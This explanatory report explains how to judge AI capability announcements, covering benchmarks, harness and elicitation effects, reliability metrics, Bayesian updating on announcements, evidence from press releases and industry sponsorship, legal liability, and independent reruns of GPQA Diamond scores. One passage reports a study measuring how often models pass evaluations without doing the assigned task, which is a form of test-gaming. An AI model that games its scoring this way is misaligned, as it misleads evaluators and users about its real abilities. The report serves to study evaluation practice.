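# Separating verified AI capability gains from promotional claims

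## What does an AI capability announcement claim?

An AI capability announcement is a public statement that an AI system can do something, usually something earlier systems could not. Most come from the system's developer, which usually also sells it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors make these announcements every few weeks, with test scores that they mostly produced themselves. Some of the claimed gains are real and large, but others prove smaller when outsiders examine them closely. Regulators and investors often have to act before any outsider has done so.

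In November 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6.2 Astra. Noam Brown, who works at the company, wrote that $20 a month now buys "a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Nobody can tell whether this is true as written, because Brown named no task and no success rate. In this report, a capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a stated task, under stated conditions, at a stated rate of success. The conditions matter as much as the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

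### How developers test a model

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks for a model (the trained program itself) and a fixed rule for scoring the results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, adds a third element, the phenomenon that the tasks and the rule are meant to measure. For example, the benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and each answer that exactly matches the correct one earns a point.

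A model by itself only produces output. To run code or click through a website, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as prompting it to write out intermediate steps, or drawing many answers and keeping the best one. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Developers make this mistake too. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that Anthropic noted in a retrospective that some of its own evaluations had lacked one or the other of these two techniques. It also describes OpenAI's 2026 playbook for outside assessments, which requires assessors to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the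 elicitation methods and the validity checks. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a score overstates or understates what the model can do.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers have several methods for detecting contamination, but none covers every type. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the tester's access, not as proof that the training data is clean.

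Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A recall test labeled "reasoning" has low construct validity even if the scoring is flawless and the developer is honest.

### One headline, several claims

When a developer announces that its new model "can do" some job, a reader typically infers at least six claims, and different evidence would refute each one.

| Claim inside the headline | Evidence that would refute it |
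|---|---|
| The system did the task once | The output is wrong, the model had seen the answer in training, or it exploited a gap in the scoring |
| It does the task reliably | Repeated runs of the same task, under the same conditions, often fail |
| It does the task without human help | Logs show people giving hints, fixing errors or picking the good output from many |
| It does the task at a bearable cost | The full bill, with failed runs and checking included, exceeds that of the buyer's alternative |
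| It does the task outside the test | The success rate drops on fresh tasks or in ordinary work |
| Customers get the version that did it | The product refuses the task or runs at a weaker setting, or the developer does not sell the tested model |

"It did the task once" is the easiest of these to prove, because one verified success is enough, even if the model fails elsewhere. But a high score alone doesn't verify a success, since models can sometimes get one without doing the assigned task. UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that the startup Gray Swan measured how often this happens across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

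A few failures can refute a claim of reliability, and no finite run of successes quite proves one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents, which are models that take actions such as clicks and keystrokes, on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. A developer could truthfully give either figure as the share of tasks the agent "can do".

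Their measure of reliability, Pass^k, is the chance that k runs of a task, drawn at random from n runs, all succeeded, averaged over all tasks. For a task with c successes in n runs, that chance is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task with two successes in three runs contributes 2/3 to Pass^1 and 0 to Pass^3.

One can't get the second figure from the first by multiplying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Pass^1 of 70.2%. If every task were a coin flip with those odds, three successes in a row would happen about 35% of the time, but the measured Pass^3 was 61.2%. The failures cluster: the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never. So somebody has to actually rerun the tasks. (Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably do better on both counts, but that doesn't remove the need for two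 counts.)

Unclear instructions caused some of the unreliability, so poor test results can understate what an agent can do. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to specify what counted as success, GPT-5's Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

The same experiments give an idea of how much help improves a model's results. With a single attempt per task, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 succeeded 51% of the time. Allowed up to five retries and told only that it had failed, it reached 62%. When a simulated user also explained what had gone wrong, it reached 73%, so roughly half of the total improvement came from the explanations. An announcement that gives the 73% without mentioning the simulated user presents the joint result of a model and a helper as the model's own. Developers do sometimes acknowledge that users may have to contribute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users of the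 6.2 models that getting the benefit might take a little extra work.

Cost can decide which model is "the best". PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, thezvi pointed out, the leading models tied at 62. Scores differ much more at the other end of the market. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and the openly downloadable DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, but Gemini cost about 13 times as much per task. Whether that extra cost is acceptable depends on the task. The price per task is also an average, since an agent's computing bill varies between identical runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*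 (2026) counts this variation as a form of unreliability.

Headlines about performance outside the test are usually extrapolations, since Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Even small changes to the test can affect results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered only cosmetic features of the desktop, the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Some announcements do report workplace results. PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This claim is much better than most because it includes a task, a place and a rate, though you can't tell from the 96% alone how often a worker stepped in.

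An announcement may describe a model that ordinary subscribers can't use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI offers that model only to approved security customers, though this restriction doesn't weaken the finding.

A single overall score also bundles different kinds of work into one average. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in eleven domains, from chip design to law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, which matters to a buyer who wants a model for programming.

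### From a score to a claim: the Stanford steps

An analyst can split a headline to find which claims to test, but still has to determine whether a given score supports a given claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policymaker's guide from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers a procedure for doing so. It condenses a longer research paper, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

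The analyst first names the object of the claim, which is what the developer says the model has or does, and decides whether it is a criterion or a construct. A criterion can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning, is abstract, so a tester can only measure it through proxies. (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a construct with a person's height, which can be measured directly.) The analyst then writes the claim as a full sentence, such as "model A can be used as a calculator" or "model A is intelligent", before asking what the evidence supports.

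A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The 75% score is a measurement. Concluding that the model can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra requires a fairly small inference. It takes a much larger one to conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning also requires common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and the contest provides little evidence of these.

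The paper distinguishes the kinds of evidence that each step requires:

- If the object of the claim is the very thing that the tester measured, the analyst checks whether the questions cover the subject (content validity) and whether the result carries over to other settings (external validity).
- If the object is a different criterion, the score must also predict it, or agree with an established measure of it (criterion validity).
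- If the object is a construct, the analyst needs construct validity on top. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability and diverge from tests of different ones, and the parts of the test should hang together as a theory of the ability would predict.

A further question, about consequences, applies throughout: what happens when people act on this reading of the score?

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and even experts with doctorates get only about 65% right. Developers have presented high GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues examine whether the same score supports each of three claims.

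The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The score mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and the format matches real academic tests, although some subfields may be missing.

A broader claim is that the model can answer specialized questions across scientific fields. GPQA alone is weak evidence for this because it covers only three subjects and is multiple-choice. Evaluators would have to either add open-ended questions and other fields, such as medicine and engineering, or show that GPQA scores track results on real graduate exams.

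The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. There is little evidence for this. The original GPQA paper did not show that the scores agree with other tests of reasoning, or that they extend to logic puzzles or philosophy. It also did not separate reasoning from subject knowledge and memorization, which seem to be the obvious rival explanations for high scores.

The verdicts are judgment calls, and the paper calls its own scoring subjective. The example has also aged. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' page on its methods, now lists the GPQA Diamond test among its "legacy" evaluations. But the procedure doesn't depend on that test, and it can be applied to Brown's sentence about GPT-6.2 Astra. There, "intelligence" is a construct and "some domains" doesn't name the object of the claim, so the analyst has to go back to OpenAI's charts and work out what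 narrower claim each one supports. The 81 Firefox flaws are a much easier case. They are a criterion, so people who know the browser's code can check them one by one without a theory of intelligence.

The steps don't check whether the score itself is accurate. If the developer ran the test badly or picked the best of many runs, a claim can be false even if its scope is stated correctly.

### Two ways to be wrong

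An analyst can believe a false claim (a false positive) or dismiss a true one (a false negative). Most advice about AI hype concerns the first error, and the Stanford guide also focuses more on it, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn that poor benchmarks could either falsely reassure policymakers about unsafe systems or lead them to restrict safe ones needlessly. In the longer paper, they also object to discarding a test because it doesn't support the most ambitious claim based on it. For example, Olympiad scores may be weak evidence of human-level reasoning but good evidence of ability in textbook algebra.

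Both errors have to go into the count, because a count of only one rewards a fixed attitude. Take an invented year with 50 capability claims, of which 30 are true. Someone who believes everything makes 20 mistakes. Someone who dismisses everything makes 30, and yet has a spotless record if the only question is how often he or she fell for hype. (The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same, so the raw totals don't settle who did better.)

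Dismissing a capability claim requires as much care as making one. "The model can't do this" is also a claim about a particular task, harness and amount of elicitation, so a failure under a weak setup refutes very little. It also matters which of the bundled claims the analyst is dismissing. Someone who learns that the GPT-5 agent solved only 36% of its desktop tasks in all ten attempts has good grounds to reject "reliably", but would be wrong to conclude that it couldn't do the rest, since it solved more than half of those at least once.

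## How much should an announcement alone change an analyst's mind?

An analyst usually has some opinion of a claim before the developer announces it. The announcement should shift that opinion by an amount that depends mostly on how often developers announce such things when they aren't true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the shift.

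### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write H for "the claim is true" and E for the evidence, which here is the announcement. P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule gives one equation for the claim being true and one for its being false:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), which is the hardest term to estimate:

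P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the new odds on the claim. The first bracket is the old odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The developer would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The announcement therefore triples the odds to 0.75, which raises the probability from 20% to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. The analyst should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

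Next, an outside lab tests the model. Suppose the model would pass with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.10 if it were false, a ratio of 9.5. If it passes, the odds rise to 0.75 × 9.5 = 7.125, or about 88%. This multiplication assumes that the lab's result is independent of the announcement, given whether the claim is true. If the lab borrowed the developer's harness and the harness has a scoring bug, the announcement and the lab's result could be wrong for the same reason, and 88% is too high.

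The starting point matters as much as the ratio does. This table gives the analyst's belief after an announcement, for three starting points and three ratios (also invented):

| Belief before | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a sudden leap) | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |
| 60% (the next step on a steady trend) | 69% | 82% | 93% |

So an analyst can reasonably believe one announcement and doubt another from the same company on the same day.

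### Ten stories from one press release

Suppose ten newspapers report the announcement. An analyst who counted each story as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the original odds by 3 ten times and end up with a probability above 99.99%.

Ten reporters working from the same press release would write much the same stories whether the claim was true or false. Once the analyst has accounted for the release, the stories have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the analyst's estimate should stay at 43%.

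Reporters sometimes check claims before publishing them. If checking would stop one false story in ten, a printed story has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, which raises the analyst's estimate from 43% to 45%. Nine more stories by reporters who phoned the same expert don't add nine independent checks. A story by one reporter who got access to the model and tested it on fresh tasks would be stronger evidence than all of them combined.

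*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compared the abstracts of 41 medical trials with their press releases and news coverage. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, meaning wording that flattered the treatment. In 16 of those cases, the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news.

AI news has also relied heavily on companies, at least in Britain. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covers eight months of AI reporting in six outlets, and nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice academia's share, according to Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. That work dates from 2018, before ChatGPT, so the proportions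 may have changed.

### What sets the ratio

Nearly every developer would announce a real gain, so the top of the ratio is close to 1 for all of them. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the bottom, which is the chance of an announcement if the claim is false.

Commercial incentive raises it. If exaggerating brings a gain G, and there is a chance p of exposure at a cost L, then exaggerating pays whenever G is larger than p × L. A funding round next month raises G. Releasing the model to people who can test it in an afternoon raises p. (Developers also announce false things in good faith, because they misread their own tests, and the ratio has to cover those cases as well.)

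A developer that publishes only the best of many runs can badly mislead an analyst even if every number it reports is true. Suppose a model that deserves the claim clears the bar in 90% of test runs, and a model that doesn't clears it by luck in 5%. If the developer makes a single run, a passing result is 18 times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one. If the developer makes 20 independent runs and publishes the best, the weaker model clears the bar at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the stronger one is nearly certain to. The ratio falls to about 1.6. An analyst who doesn't know how many runs the developer made can't tell which ratio applies.

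A developer can also choose which model to run on each benchmark, or which benchmarks to report. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's 2025 model family, Llama 4, "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the more ordinary practice of publishing only the benchmarks on which a model does well.

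But the risk of being caught may discourage exaggeration. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated claims about cause and effect in press releases after researchers began examining them. The timing fits this explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### When a claim costs nothing to make

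Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that when speaker and listener want different things, cheap talk can convey information only in coarse categories, and only if their interests are fairly close.

In an AI version of their standard example, a model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows it. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, but the developer wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. The developer can't credibly state an exact number, because if the buyer took such numbers at face value, the developer would have a reason to add 10 to each.

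Two vague messages can still inform the buyer. If developers say "modest" for qualities from 0 to 30 and "excellent" for 30 to 100, the buyer assumes the midpoint, 15 or 65. A developer whose model is exactly at 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 30, "modest" gets a developer closer to the estimate it wants, and above 30 "excellent" does, so no developer has a reason to lie.

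With a bias of 25 points or more, even the two messages carry no information, and the buyer should ignore what the developer says. A developer that wants the highest possible estimate has a bias well above 25. Noam Brown's line about GPT-6.2 Astra and top human intelligence is close to pure cheap talk, because almost no test result could embarrass him. A precise claim about a model that goes on sale tomorrow isn't cheap talk, which is how an announcement can have a ratio of 3.

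### When silence is evidence

Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied a seller who can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can verify anything the seller reveals. Suppose a model's score on some test is 20, 40, 60 or 80, with equal probability, and buyers know the developer has the score. If no developer published, buyers would assume the average, 50, so developers with 60 or 80 would rather publish. Buyers then know that the silent ones have 20 or 40 and assume 30, so a developer with 40 publishes too. That leaves only developers with a 20 with no reason to publish, so buyers can treat silence as a 20.

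A missing number is therefore evidence against the claim. In this section's first example, the developer announces with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, so it stays silent with probability 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.7 when it is false. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, which lowers a belief of 20% to about 3%.

The argument is much weaker if the developer may never have run the test. Suppose half of all developers have no score, and their models average 50 like the rest. Developers with scores of 20 or 40 can now stay silent and be mistaken for developers who never ran the test. The average quality of models without a published score then rises from 20 to about 43, only a little below the overall average of 50.

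Developers can also have innocent reasons for leaving information out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risk with a reporting checklist, suggests that developers may withhold examples because these could reveal security-relevant information, or because published test items could end up in training data. For tests of dangerous abilities, it is also unclear whether a developer would consider a high or a low score the better result.

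Buyers also have to be able to check what the developer publishes. A score that outsiders cannot reproduce is still an unverifiable claim, however precise it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results on release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. If Milgrom's argument held fully in this industry, most of the other nine would have published something.

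A missing benchmark result is most informative when the analyst knows that the developer has the number. The usual case is a benchmark that the company reported for three models in a row and left out for the next one. But the benchmark may have become too easy, so it's worth checking whether competitors still report it.

### How much do press releases and sponsors exaggerate?

The numbers so far are invented, because nobody has measured the ratio for AI announcements. Health research has better data. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

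| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories exaggerated, if the release was | News stories exaggerated, if the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behavior | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that when a press release exaggerated, the odds that a news story did too were 6.5 times as high for advice to readers, 20 times as high for causal claims, and 56 times as high for applying animal results to humans. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some of the papers used as the baseline may also have been too cautious or already exaggerated, and Sumner and colleagues think exaggeration is more common.

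For causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated press releases got some news coverage, against 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Releases with caveats about causation did no worse than releases without them. So a careful press release probably loses little coverage, although the groups compared may have differed in how newsworthy the research was.

Universities mostly don't sell the treatments they write about. The best evidence about sellers is a Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). It pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality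 of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

The usual signs of poor methods didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got the treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. An analyst who checks only whether a company ran its test competently could miss this kind of bias.

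Sponsored trials are only 1.27 times as likely to come out favorable, but that can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial comes out favorable for 80% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. The ratio is 4, and half of all independent trials are favorable. Among sponsored trials, the share is 63.5%. In the worst case, the whole increase would come from drugs that don't work, so their rate would rise from 20% to 47% and the ratio would drop to 1.7. In the best case, companies just sponsor trials of better drugs and the ratio barely changes, but Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is a real industry bias.

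More recent figures show how rarely a sponsor gets bad news. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. (Heavily cited trials are probably successful more often than most.)

### Is there a comparable study of AI?

Apparently nobody has yet repeated Sumner and colleagues' work with AI companies' press releases. One obstacle is that AI announcements often have no peer-reviewed paper behind them, and so no agreed baseline for measuring exaggeration.

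*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) is probably the closest counterpart. It examines 40 technical reports on openly downloadable language models, sampled at random from 64. The reports made 73 claims that some feature of the design or training was new. For 19 (26%), the developers had compared the model with and without the feature, holding everything else equal. For 20, they had changed other things at the same time, and for 34, they gave no comparison.

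Those claims concern what is new in a model, not what it can do. Language models also did the coding, and a third model settled 33 of the 73 claims because the first two disagreed or only one had listed the claim. Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of 17 claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, likewise calls none of them false. It considers several very probably correct even though the published tests don't support them.

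The evidence is thinner for AI news. *AnthroScore* (2024) found that headlines describe AI in more human terms than research abstracts do. This may mislead readers, but it isn't the same as overstating a result.

Academic papers can mislead in the opposite direction by testing old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the most capable model evaluated was GPT-3.5 or an older model. A reader who took those 810 papers as evidence about current AI would badly underestimate it.

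I expect AI reporters to copy press releases as health reporters do, since both work fast from material they can't easily test.

The effects may differ in size for AI announcements. AI companies have more to gain from exaggerating than a university press office does, and no regulator requires them to register a test before running it, as drug companies often must with trials. But customers can try a new model within hours of its release, while a patient can't tell from one course of pills whether a drug beats a placebo. People should therefore discover false claims about AI products sooner, as long as the company sells the model it tested.

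### Does legal liability make a statement more credible?

A statement is stronger evidence when whoever makes it could lose money in court if it is false. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. They paid $400,000 in total (SEC, 2024). Delphia had already corrected a formal filing, but kept making similar statements in social media posts, messages to clients and a press release. The SEC counted those against it too, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Charges Investment Advisers with Making False and Misleading Statements* (2024).

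According to the SEC's complaint, Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases without human help, while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority. He raised over $42 million (Nisli 2026, *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*). A news report exposed the practice in June 2022, but the authorities didn't bring charges until April 2025, after investors who relied on the law to keep him honest had lost their money.

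The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). The SEC brought no such cases in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes those three as disputes over whether the defendants used AI at all. One defendant had advertised trading signals with 98% accuracy and, the SEC alleges, had no genuine trading platform.

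None of these cases concerned a real model with an inflated benchmark score, and the next wave may not either. After the SEC's enforcement director warned AI companies about their disclosures in October 2026, Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) predicted that new cases would focus on the finances behind the industry. Private investors also sue. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) cites a count showing that AI-related securities class actions more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but a lawsuit shows only that someone has made an allegation. For now, the law probably does more to deter companies from selling fake products than from testing real ones under favorable conditions.

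A share prospectus carries more legal risk than a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Investors who sue over a blog post usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, and prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

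Anthropic took on this risk in November 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Suppose the lawyers and bankers who check a prospectus cut the chance of a false claim getting through from 0.3 to 0.1. The likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to 9, which would raise a 20% belief to 69% instead of 43%.

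A company's statement is useful evidence only if it is definite enough to be false. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing's claim that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", which would be hard to disprove without an agreed measure of adoption. The filing also has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and would do so whether or not trouble was likely, so the warnings should also change an analyst's mind very little.

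Liability doesn't guarantee a full account either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was playing down the dangers of its technology to sound like a normal business. A capability figure that appears on a company's blog but not in its prospectus deserves a second look, because the lawyers may have been unable to substantiate it, though they may also have thought shareholders wouldn't care.

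## Do developers' own scores hold up when others run the tests?

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test within days. A rerun is an independent replication if the people doing it neither work for the developer nor take its direction. Replications mostly agree with developers' own scores on a simple multiple-choice test, but the two can differ widely on harder tests. In the best-known cases, this was mainly because the scores came from different systems.

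### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Epoch AI used each developer's best performer among the models it had tested that were released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral hadn't reported one, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's score, which Mistral had endorsed.

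For each model, Epoch AI calculated z by dividing the gap between the two scores by the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of Epoch's own score. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time (p below 0.05).

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
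| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
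| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No gap was close to statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had used majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and the tester keeps the most common answer.

This is good evidence against large inflation. If a developer had added ten points to its score, the comparison would almost certainly have shown it.

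### How much inflation could the comparison miss?

Small inflation is much harder to rule out. OpenAI could have reported 88.7% for GPT-5, more than four points above Epoch AI's figure, without the difference being statistically significant. With a standard error of 2.6 points, inflating a score by two points would produce a significant difference only about one time in eight.

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The data are therefore consistent with an average inflation of anywhere from zero to three points.

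The test is imprecise because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. For one run on n questions with a score of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 75%, that is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or 3.1 percentage points, so two models whose scores differ by six points may be equally good.

That formula includes luck in which questions the test contains. Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so this luck affects both scores alike, and only the model's inconsistency between runs should make them differ. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 30%. It averages 75%, and the standard error of one run is only √(0.3 × 0.25 / 198), or 1.9 points. Averaging 16 runs reduces the error to 0.5 points. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question could reveal inflation of a point or two, but developers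 would have to publish the model's answer to every question.

The comparison also covers only one model per developer and a single test that is unusually easy to run. It is much weaker evidence about tests that require the model to use tools.

### Why honest reruns differ

Two teams can test the same model in good faith and still use different prompts and settings. A newsletter post from Epoch AI shows that four widely used testing programs each use a different prompt for GPQA Diamond. Their default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, also ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that spread.

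The harness makes a larger difference when the model has to act. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A team that wants to compare models fairly will run them all in the same harness, but one that wants to know the most a model can do will probably use the developer's own product.

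The agent then needs a working computer environment. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If the test allows web search, the agent may find the answers online. Some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers or play a customer, and which model is used can affect the score considerably.

Scores also depend on the software interface through which the tester reaches the model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, between its own interface and the common one that most testing software supports. That figure is the company's own and is unusually large. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

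Finally, companies other than the developer often host downloadable models. Epoch AI found that scores varied with the host for every model it tested. Some hosts returned errors under load, cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Amazon's service never received the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at running newer models, which are the ones outsiders most want to test.

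### Outside scores can be too low

Most of these faults lower a score, so a rerun that scores below the developer's figure is weak evidence of exaggeration until someone rules the faults out.

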